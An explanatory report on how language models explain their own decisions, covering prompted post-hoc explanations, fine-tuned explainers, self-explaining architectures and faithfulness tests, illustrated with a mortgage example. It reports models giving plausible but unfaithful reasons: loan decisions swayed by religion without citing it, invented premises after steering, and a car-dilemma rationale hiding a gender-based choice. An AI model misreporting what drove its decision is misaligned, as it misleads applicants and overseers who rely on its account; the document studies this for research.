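# Natural-language explanations of model decisions: prompting after the decision, fine-tuning, and self-explaining models

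## What are the three ways to have a model's decision explained in words?

A natural-language explanation is a sentence or short passage that states why a machine-learning model made a decision, such as refusing a loan, flagging a message or preferring one job applicant to another. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can both make such decisions and write about them. Developers can get these explanations in three ways. They can ask a trained model for its reasons after it has decided, train a model further to produce explanations, or build a model that computes its decision from the explanation it shows.

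Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide mortgage applications, and the model declines one. It would have approved the application if only the applicant's postcode had been different, but nobody at the lender has tested this. An employee prompts the model to explain the decision, and it generates the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high for the stated income.

That reply is a *prompted explanation*, which is text that a generative model writes when someone asks it to explain a decision it has already made. The lender has not changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

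To get a *fine-tuned explainer*, the lender would first train either the deciding model or a separate one further on examples of explanations. The result depends heavily on the examples. If they were reasons that loan officers once wrote, the explainer would probably write about debts and income, as loan officers do. It might instead write that the postcode decided this case if it were trained on records of what the deciding model did when someone altered each line of a form.

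A *self-explaining model* would score each factor on a short list and add up the scores. Its output might read "debt burden −1, stable employment +2, location −3, total −2, declined." The output includes the location score because the total can't be calculated without it.

A real model has behaved much like the one in the invented case. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in a single attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rejected one version and approved the other. It cited religion in neither response. In the rejection it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and in the approval it wrote that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved the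 minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, a small but systematic effect. Among the responses where the decision flipped, only 12.4% gave religion as a reason. The model wrote this reasoning along with its decision, whereas in the mortgage example it gives its explanation in answer to a later question.

Two questions separate the approaches: when the explanation arises relative to the decision, and what someone changed in the model to obtain it.

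| Approach | When the explanation arises | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted explanation | After the decision | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned explainer | Before, after or together with the decision, depending on the training | The weights |
| Self-explaining model | Before the decision, which the model computes from it | The architecture, and the training that goes with it |

### The order of decision and explanation

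Let x stand for the input (the application form), y for the decision and z for the explanation, and let p(y | x) be the probability that a model gives to decision y once it has read x. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, distinguishes these orders:

- Decide, then explain: draw y from p(y | x), then draw z from p(z | x, y).
- Explain, then decide: draw z from p(z | x), then draw y from p(y | x, z).
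- Both together: draw the pair (y, z) from p(y, z | x).

With prompting after the decision, the model decides first and then explains. The probability of the decision, p(y | x), does not include the explanation z, so the explanation cannot have influenced the decision. The explanation depends on the form and the verdict, which are all the model needs to write a good account of debts and income.

The joint formula doesn't specify whether the verdict or the reason comes first. By the chain rule of probability, p(y, z | x) equals both p(y | x) · p(z | x, y) and p(z | x) · p(y | x, z). A language model that writes one word at a time still has to write one before the other. The joint approach differs from the others in its training, in which one model learns to produce both the verdict and the reason.

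In a stricter variant of "explain, then decide", the deciding step sees only the explanation and not the input, so p(y | x, z) becomes p(y | z). *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) includes an early example. The paper collected human explanations for a task in which a model labels whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One model chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. Another wrote the explanation first, and a separately trained network chose the label from that explanation alone. Label accuracy was 83.96% with the first model and 81.71% with the second, while the share of correct explanations in a hand-marked sample rose from 34.68% to 64.27%. Some of that gain may reflect tuning, since the team selected the first model for its labels and the second for its explanations. An explanation counted as correct if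 it gave a sound argument for the label, even if it did not describe how the network chose that label.

Cutting off the input appeals to the lender because the postcode could then affect the decision only through the explanation, but it also throws away information. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tested this on commonsense questions with reasons written by people. A model that saw only the reason and the answer options chose correctly 84.84% of the time, against 90.42% for a model that also saw the question. On a version of the dataset with five options instead of three, the figures were 68.63% and 80.84%. Many of the reasons make little sense without the question, because people wrote them to go with it.

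*Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) formalises it as a chain drawn from the input, followed by an answer drawn from both the input and the chain. This is the looser form of "explain, then decide", in which the postcode can still affect the decision without appearing in the text. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) instead classes chain of thought as "predict-and-explain", and reserves "explain-then-predict" for methods that decide from the explanation alone. Under either label, a model with a chain of thought is not yet a self-explaining model, because its answer can still depend directly on the input.

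Even if a lender asks a model to give its reasons before its decision, the model may already have decided. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases the probe succeeded before the model had written any of its reasoning. When the team pushed the internal activity towards the opposite choice, behaviour flipped in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, which suggests that early commitment varies a good deal from task to task. The reasoning text often went on to justify the new choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports the same pattern for final answers. Models steered towards wrong answers sometimes made up premises to support them, and sometimes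 drew conclusions that did not follow from their premises.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation that earlier work had often conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation.

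The mortgage reply about debts is plausible, because a loan officer could have written it, but unfaithful, because it omits the postcode. The reply "because of the postcode" would be faithful, but many applicants would find it a baffling reason to refuse someone credit. If the debts had been the deciding factor, the same reply about debts would have been both plausible and faithful, so the employee can't tell whether it is faithful by reading it more closely.

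Faithfulness is also separate from whether the decision was right. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model can decide wrongly and faithfully explain how it did so. Such an explanation would be useful to the lender because it exposes the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite danger, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show that judge.

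The same authors argue that anyone who understood a model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. Readers' ratings and comparisons with human-written reasons therefore measure plausibility. Evidence about faithfulness has to come from the model's behaviour or internals. For example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on related inputs.

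Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Suppose the declined applicant would also have been approved with the same postcode and no debts. Then either a different postcode or no debts would have reversed the decision. The model's reply mentions the debts but omits the postcode, so it is incomplete, but calling it simply false would be too harsh. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a strict yes-or-no standard is unproductive, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something and a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a kind of explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The lender's concern is whether the explanation omits a factor it would have wanted to know about, as this one does by leaving out the postcode.

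### What "self-explaining" means

The literature uses three similar terms for different things. One is *self-explanations*, which *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) uses for the justifications that chat models write for their own outputs. In the paper's opening example, Meta's Llama 2 rejects a résumé for a senior software job. It is then asked for a minimal edit that would change the answer to yes, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. In a fresh session, it accepts the edited résumé. Other authors use the term more broadly. Herrewijnen and colleagues, for example, also apply it to chain of thought.

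A *self-rationalising* model is a kind of fine-tuned explainer that has learned to output a label and a free-text reason together. Wiegreffe and colleagues, who use the term this way, caution that a large network could learn to label well and to imitate human reasons well without the two skills sharing anything inside it. The model's reasons therefore need testing like any others.

*Self-explaining*, in the sense of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, is a matter of architecture. Their models have the form

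f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)).

Each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly a concept is present in the input, each θᵢ(x) is the concept's weight for that input, and g combines the products, in the simplest case by adding them. In the mortgage example, "location −3" would be one of these products. The explanation is the list of concepts with their weights. The definition also requires k, the number of concepts, to be small and the weights to change only gradually between similar inputs, so that similar applicants receive similar explanations. The words in the explanation are the names of the concepts, so it is closer to an itemised bill than to a paragraph of reasons.

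*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-explaining" for ordinary chat models that can talk about their own answers, although nothing in the structure of such a model ties the explanation to the answer. This report uses the term only for models whose structure does tie the two together. It calls an answer to a question about a past decision a prompted explanation, even where the source uses another name.

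### Explanation by design or explanation afterwards

The vocabulary reflects an older dispute about whether a model can be explained if it wasn't designed to be. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it can't, at least where the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An approximation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

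Even an explanation that matches all of a model's predictions may misdescribe how the model makes them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, which the model never uses. Rudin also argues that a model need not be opaque to be accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful columns. A set of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

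Rudin was criticising separate, simpler models that imitate an opaque one, and her argument applies only partly to explanations in words. "A different postcode would have reversed this decision" can be entirely true while leaving out nearly everything the model computed, so "must be wrong" weakens to "must be incomplete". Her point about substitute features still applies fully. If applicants from the disfavoured postcodes also tend to have more debt, an explanation based on debt will fit most of the lender's refusals and still miss the real reason for them.

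Those who explain finished models answer that an approximate explanation can be good enough. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that such explanations can justify scientific understanding, provided that researchers acknowledge the approximation and test it against evidence. Oh covers predictive models in science and explicitly excludes generative models, so extending the defence to chatbots would need further argument. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) summarises the critics' claim that post-hoc explanations are mere rationalisations, which keep users from questioning an opaque system.

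*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) provides evidence on this disagreement. It compares models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The opaque model reached 0.917, an interpretable model 0.900, and a predictor built only from the opaque model's explanations 0.895. These explanations were feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed. On those data, users could keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the interpretable one would have shown them. But a predictor can score well even when the explanations it is built from are unfaithful, as Rudin's race example shows. Rudin's side could also cite the small gap of 0.017 between the opaque and interpretable models.

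Designing a model to be interpretable doesn't guarantee that it is, either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a component that assigns weights to the words of an input. Many researchers once read those weights as a list of the important words. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues explain that this reading failed because the weights apply to internal representations that the network has already mixed, so a high weight at one word's position may reflect information from another word. They are equally critical of researchers who explain decisions after they are made, who they say keep proposing methods and then debunking them.

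Madsen and colleagues describe three approaches that belong to neither camp. Developers can optimise a model so that an existing explanation method becomes faithful when applied to it. They can train a model so that the faithfulness of an explanation is easy to measure, and then search for the explanation that scores best. Training on inputs with missing words does this, because deleting a supposedly important word then no longer confuses the model. Or they can have the model state its own reasons, which includes prompted explanations. Madsen and colleagues are most wary of this third approach. The same weights produce the decision and the explanation, so the model could in principle draw on everything behind the decision. But the model learned from explanations written by people, who cannot see inside it, and that kind of training rewards convincing text.

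Researchers who favour building models to be interpretable have meanwhile turned to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Guide Labs, presents Steerling-8B, a model of about eight billion parameters that passes its predictions through a layer of human-named concepts. This constraint lowered performance by a small amount that stayed constant across a thousandfold range of computing power. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models, which had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This weakens the old objection that interpretable models cannot compete with ordinary ones. It does not fully answer Jacovi and Goldberg, because the model has a second channel for whatever the named concepts fail to capture, and part of each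 prediction can pass through it unnamed.

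## What happens when a model is asked to explain a decision it has already made?

Prompting a model for an explanation takes far less work than building an interpretable architecture, because it needs only one more message. In the mortgage example, the lender's system sends the model an application, x, and receives the decision, y, which is "Declined". An employee then types a request for reasons, q, and the model generates an explanation, z.

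A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Chat works the same way. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, describe how open chat models join all the messages into a single text, with a label before each to show who wrote it. The model continues that text after a final label that marks its own turn.

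The model therefore receives the application, its one-word decision and the employee's request as one document. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the explanation, then

p(z | x, y, q) = p(z₁ | x, y, q) · p(z₂ | x, y, q, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, y, q, z₁, z₂) · …

This is the same operation that produced "Declined". The model has no separate procedure for looking up its reasons.

The request for an explanation and the explanation itself both come after the decision, so neither can influence it. A model that rejected a mortgage application might approve it when asked to explain, but that would be a second decision, based on a longer text that includes the first decision and the request.

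If the lender asks for a decision and reasons in a single prompt, the decision comes from p(y | x, q) rather than p(y | x). The request for reasons can then affect the decision, even if the model has to write its decision first. A model that must justify itself might, for example, refuse fewer borderline applicants. Huang and colleagues used single prompts of this kind to classify film reviews, to limit the number of turns. In their "predict-and-explain" version, the model classified each review before explaining its verdict, but it had already read the instruction to explain, which could have affected the verdict. A lender that wants to understand its system's ordinary decisions should ask for reasons afterwards, in a separate message.

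The survey *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an explanation written after the decision can be more faithful because the model conditions it on that decision. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) offers some support, reporting that explanations after the answer tracked influential objects in images better than reasoning before it. But an explanation can fit a refusal, as the one about debts does, without giving the real cause.

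### What the explanation can draw on

When the model explains its decision, it can use the same weights that produced the decision, the text so far, and the activations for that text, which are the numbers each layer computes at each token. Attention lets the computation at a later token use activations from earlier ones, including those from when the model was about to write "Declined", so the model may still have access to traces of whatever led it to decline.

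None of this is a record of why the model chose "Declined". Nothing in the activations marks which of them caused the decision, and the text contains the same word whether the model gave it a probability of 51% or 99%. The claim "a different postcode would have reversed this decision" is about a form the model never processed, so the model can only predict what the result would have been.

The model has no memory of the conversation beyond the saved text. If the employee reopens the conversation a month later, the model recomputes the activations from that text. If the weights haven't changed, the activations will be the same apart from small numerical differences.

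### Explaining an answer that someone else chose

This procedure does not require the model to have made the decision itself. In an early version, described in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, questions with the correct answers and had it write the justifications. The prompt began with "Let's explain classification decisions", followed by 8 to 24 worked examples, and ended with a new question, its label and the word "why?". In one item, the question was whether a dog that carries an object in the snow is asleep in its dog house, and the label was "false". GPT-3 continued, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

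The team supplied the correct labels because, in pilot studies, its members had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the label. GPT-3 also wrote competitive explanations for correct labels that it did not choose when it had to answer by itself.

When the team wrote the worked examples itself, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to a crowdworker's in 78.9% of cases on one set of commonsense questions, and preferred the crowdworker's in 7.2%. Many of the crowdworkers' explanations in that set were ungrammatical. Against a better-written set for the same kind of question, raters were almost evenly split, 45.7% to 44.5%. On a task about pairs of sentences, they preferred the crowdworkers' explanations by 49.6% to 40.7%.

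Crowdworkers' explanations were a low standard for comparison, however. All three raters found GPT-3's explanation acceptable for only 46.3% of the commonsense questions and 31.5% of the sentence pairs. The team therefore collected five candidate explanations for each item. At least one of the five was acceptable to all three raters for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs. The team trained a second model on the raters' yes-or-no judgments to filter the candidates automatically.

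That filter selected for plausibility. Raters' approval correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with factual accuracy (0.17), and hardly at all with whether the explanation added new information (0.05). The filter did not test faithfulness, since GPT-3 had made no decision for the explanation to reflect. Today's chat models can answer "why?" without worked examples, and people usually ask them about decisions the models themselves have made. But the lender's model could presumably also write a fluent defence of a decision it never made.

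*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; experiments first released in 2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can tell their own answers from anyone else's, which a model that can defend any label might be unable to do. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". On the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically answered, correctly, that they had not meant it.

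A model could get this right by using the sentence to work out again what it would have said, or by drawing on activations from before the reply, when it was preparing its own answer. To test which it does, Lindsey recorded the model's activity when asked about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words, which gave a pattern of activations for "bread". Lindsey then added this pattern to the activations on the original sentence, so that the model would seem to have had bread in mind before the word appeared.

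Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the placed word less often when the matching activation pattern was added before that word. Patterns for unrelated words had a smaller effect. Adding the matching pattern after the placed word, while the model processed the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The text was the same in every case, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier activations.

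Although this is good evidence that a prompted explanation can draw on more than the visible text, it gives little reason to expect the explanation to be right. When Opus 4.1 accepted a placed word as its own, it also made up a reason why the word had come to mind, when the real cause was Lindsey's intervention. In the "bread" example, it gave a strained reason and backed away from it in the same reply. Similarly, the lender's model might correctly report that the refusal was its own and still invent the reasons for it.

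The ability is also unreliable. When another of Lindsey's experiments asked Opus 4.1 directly whether it noticed an injected concept, the model detected and correctly named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated that experiment on large open models. These could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. The lender would therefore find it hard to tell whether a model that detected some influence on its decision had named it correctly.

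### When the model reasons before it decides

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, c, before its answer, and the company that runs it usually hides most or all of c. Here "after the decision" means after the final answer, so the employee's request comes after both c and the verdict. The model may write a new chain of thought before it replies to the request.

The model may have been leaning toward its answer well before that point. *Therefore I am. I Think* found early signs of this in decisions to call a tool, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* measures it for final answers. Its team tested five chat models, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. They recorded each model's activations at the last token before the chain of thought and trained a probe to predict the eventual answer from them.

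The probe's AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was at least 0.988 for every model when the task was spotting anachronisms in statements about history, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Writing out the reasoning also helped most on deduction, where Google's Gemma 2 9B got 65.4% of the problems right without a chain of thought and 89.6% with one. The models seem to have computed the harder answers while writing and the easier ones mostly beforehand.

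An answer that a probe can predict is not necessarily fixed in advance, at least in the small models the team tested. When the team replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when it inserted reasoning with a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task. In the one reasoning model the team tried, the probe had some success, but pushing the activations towards the other answer rarely changed the answer the model gave.

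If the mortgage model's chain of thought only justifies a refusal the model was already likely to produce, a later explanation could summarise that chain accurately without mentioning the postcode, even if the postcode affected the decision.

The model can only summarise the chain if it still has it. If the hidden reasoning remains in context, the explanation comes from p(z | x, c, y, q), and otherwise from p(z | x, y, q). Current models differ on this:

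- **Claude.** According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, Opus models from 4.5, Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from earlier turns by default. With older models, Anthropic's system strips it out once the user sends a new message.
- **GPT.** In its guide to reasoning models, OpenAI states that models released before GPT-5.6 do not receive reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models do. GPT-6.1 Sol supports it too. A field in each response shows which setting applied.
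- **Gemini.** Google's models return the reasoning in encrypted form, and Google's *Thought Signatures* advises developers to send it back unchanged with the next message.

In each case, the reasoning has to be included with the conversation, so an employee who copies only the visible messages into a new session loses it. Switching models can also remove it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that some Claude models cannot use reasoning from others, and that a routing system or a fallback after a refusal may switch models even when the developer's code doesn't specify a switch. The second model then answers without the first one's reasoning, and the employee might not notice.

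Even when the model has its earlier reasoning, the employee cannot compare the explanation with the original. OpenAI does not return the raw text, and Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply, so asking for the reasons for the decision is safer than asking for a transcript of the thinking.

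### Designing the request

The lender can choose whether to put a few worked examples in the prompt. Examples make the explanations more uniform, but the model may copy their wording and content as well as their layout. When the GPT-3 team used examples from one crowdsourced dataset, the model reproduced stock phrases from it, including a spelling mistake. If every example in the lender's prompt cites debts, the next explanation will probably cite debts too.

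Free-text answers are easy to read, but they can leave unclear how much each factor counted. A ranking of the entries on the form is more definite. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score every word of a film review between −1 and 1, to three decimal places. They struggled to get a consistent layout until they asked for a Python list. They also worried that such an unnatural format might make the scores less faithful, so they tried a version that asked only for the most important words. The precision of the scores may have been illusory, since the only values in one sample reply were 0, 0.5 and 0.75.

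A third option is to ask for a counterfactual, a change to the application that would have reversed the decision. The lender can test the answer by submitting the changed form in a fresh session, as Madsen and colleagues did with the résumé.

The employee can also request the explanation in a fresh session by pasting in the application and the decision. The weights are the same, but the model computes its activations from a different text, which lacks the original instructions unless the employee copies them too. The employee can paste in "Approved" instead of "Declined" to check whether the model gives an equally confident explanation for approval. If it does, its explanation of the refusal deserves less trust.

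The lender could also ask a different model to explain the decision. That model has different weights and no access to the first one's activations, so if it sees only the form and the verdict, it can only guess at the reasons. It does better if it can test how changes to the input affect the decision. Wu and colleagues describe a method in which a language model picks out the important words in a text and replaces them so that a separate classifier changes its label. Similarly, a second model that reran the mortgage application with a different postcode would see whether the decision changed, which the deciding model could only predict from its single run.

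For a request in the same conversation, with no examples, the employee might write:

> You declined the mortgage application above. Explain that decision to the loan officer who will review it. Do not reconsider it.
>
> 1. In two or three sentences, state what led to the decision.
> 2. List the entries on the form that influenced it, most important first. Include any that a lender should not rely on.
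> 3. Give the smallest change to a single entry that would have led you to approve the application.
>
> If you cannot tell what influenced the decision, say so instead of guessing.

The second item lets the model mention the postcode, which it might otherwise leave out. But it also makes such a mention harder to interpret, because the model may include the postcode only to satisfy the request, even if it played no part in the decision. The last line allows an admission of ignorance but can't guarantee one. The third item is the easiest to check. If the model's answer is that lower debts would have led to approval, the lender can lower the debts on the form, leave the postcode unchanged and run the application again.

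## How well do prompted explanations match what drove the decision?

The employee can test one part of the model's explanation by rerunning the form with the change it proposed, such as lower debts. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar test, scoring each edit a model proposes on whether it flips the model's own prediction, how little it changes the text, and how much it overlaps with the evidence people marked. But this check only covers factors the model has named, so if the explanation omits the postcode, the employee has no proposed postcode change to test.

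Researchers look for omissions with two broader tests. In a *mention test*, they edit part of the input, then record whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the edit. In a *prediction test*, they measure whether reading the model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's decisions on similar inputs.

### Does the explanation mention what changed the decision?

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, ran mention tests on 75 models. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions from three datasets and kept the 5% of altered sentences that a language model rated most natural. They then ran each question with and without the extra word in separate sessions.

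In one question, Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5 72B received a text about a teacher telling her students to be quiet in a museum. The model answered that the text neither supports nor contradicts the statement that she wants them to enjoy a field trip. When the statement said "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned "exultantly".

Another question was whether an older man sweeping the ground is outdoors. The model was almost certain that the text didn't show whether he was. When the team changed the "building" that someone else was entering to a "greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that the text did show the man was outdoors. It explained only that he was sweeping the ground. A reader would find nothing odd in that explanation, but it doesn't account for the new answer, because he was also sweeping the ground in the original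 text.

The simplest score is the share of decision-changing edits that the explanations mention, such as the 12.4% that Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion in loan decisions. However, a model could score 100% by repeating the entire input in every explanation, without showing the reader which parts mattered.

The influence-mention correlation, or *Phi-CCT*, avoids this by also counting mentions of changes that had no effect. Suppose the lender makes one change to each of 100 application forms and asks for an explanation of each new decision:

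| | Explanation mentions the change | Explanation omits the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Decision stayed the same | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If a and b are the counts in the top row, and c and d those in the row below, then

Phi-CCT = (a·d − b·c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

= (12·72 − 8·8) / √(20 · 80 · 20 · 80) = 800 / 1,600 = 0.5.

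A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned exactly the changes that altered a decision, and a score of 0 would mean that a mention gave no information about whether the change mattered. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same idea in training, rewarding a model for mentioning factors that changed the decision and leaving out those that didn't.

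Phi-CCT depends on how long the explanations are. Suppose the lender asks for more detail, and the explanations now mention 18 of the 20 influential changes but also 40 of the 80 others. The score falls to 0.32. A lender worried about postcodes might still prefer the longer explanations, because they omit fewer of the real causes.

The score also depends on how often the changes alter a decision. If only 2% of them did, and the explanations mentioned influential and uninfluential changes at the same rates as in the table, Phi-CCT would be 0.22 instead of 0.5. The rate was even lower on one of the three datasets, where only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. Siegel and colleagues therefore also propose a score that does not depend on how often decisions change. They ask for explanations of several lengths, plot the share of influential changes mentioned against the share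 of uninfluential ones, and measure the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones.

Neither score can detect a redundant reason. If the applicant's debts and postcode were each enough for a refusal, changing only one would not change the decision, so the test would count that factor as unimportant. The team also detected mentions by matching words, which counted explanations that called the inserted word irrelevant and missed those that used a synonym.

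Early tests of this general kind gave mostly discouraging results. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer. Sometimes the cue changed a model's answer but the model's reasoning did not mention it. That reasoning came before the answer, so the result concerns chains of thought, not explanations prompted after the decision. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model might not have recognised the cue as an influence, in which case it could hardly have reported it.

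Huang and colleagues had more mixed results with film reviews. The importance scores that ChatGPT gave to words were about as faithful as those from two standard methods that delete words and measure the effect, but ChatGPT's scores were very different from theirs. Madsen and colleagues found that faithfulness varied so much between models and datasets that explanations "cannot generally be trusted". They saw no reason to place more trust in free-form explanations, which are harder to check. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), among others, for the finding that a model may still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. This would cast doubt on an explanation that attributes the prediction to those words.

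More recent results are better. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the same family, and that scores on every measure rose with accuracy on the task. But they caution that this may not come from models having access to what drove their decisions. On commonsense questions, the reason people expect is usually also the one that leads to the right answer, so a model that has learned to answer well and to write reasons people find natural will often be faithful by coincidence. This coincidence doesn't occur with the mortgage model, because people expect the reason to be debt and the real one is the postcode.

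### Does the explanation help an observer predict the model?

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran prediction tests on 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models made two-way decisions on cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, or, in a moral dilemma, which group of pedestrians a car should hit. The team paired each case with a similar one, making 1,000 pairs per dataset. Except in the moral dilemmas, the paired cases differed in one or two features and both came from the original dataset, so their combinations of features were realistic.

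Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case, the model's decision on it and the second case, and predicted the model's decision on the second. It did this once without the model's explanation of its first decision and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. Observers who are already accurate have less room to improve, so the team divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

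Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (100% − accuracy without).

For Qwen 3 32B, the observers were right 71.18% of the time without explanations and 81.44% with them, so

(81.44 − 71.18) / (100 − 71.18) = 10.26 / 28.82 = 35.6%.

The explanations therefore removed a little over a third of the observers' errors. The observers were still wrong in nearly one case in five.

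On average, explanations from each of the 18 models helped. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The gain rose with every increase in model size in the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, below the 33.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less powerful model. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

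The subject of the decision mattered more. Averaged over all models, the gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models made the observers less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

One dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. A car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

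Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models that they list. The explanations may not have caused all of these errors, because the definition does not require that the observers would have predicted correctly without them.

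Mayne and colleagues checked whether explanations were more misleading about sensitive characteristics. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, whereas a change in race, sex or age made almost no difference. The team infers that the misleading explanations came mostly from difficulty in describing complicated criteria, not from concealment of social bias. This inference is less certain given their results on questions about social stereotypes, where the gains for the two models tested were only 9.4% and 2.9%.

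A good average score would not reassure the lender much either. If the postcode decides only a few applications in a hundred, explanations that correctly describe the role of debt and income will help observers predict nearly all the other decisions, so the score could be high even if every explanation omitted the postcode. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

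These figures cover explanations written before a decision as well as after it, because the team randomly varied the order and the main results combine both. Unlike the mortgage model, these models were also told before deciding that they had to explain their decisions.

### Would anyone's explanation help as much?

Observers might benefit from any sensible explanation, whether or not it came from the model that made the decision. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had reached the same decision. They used the three best models from each family.

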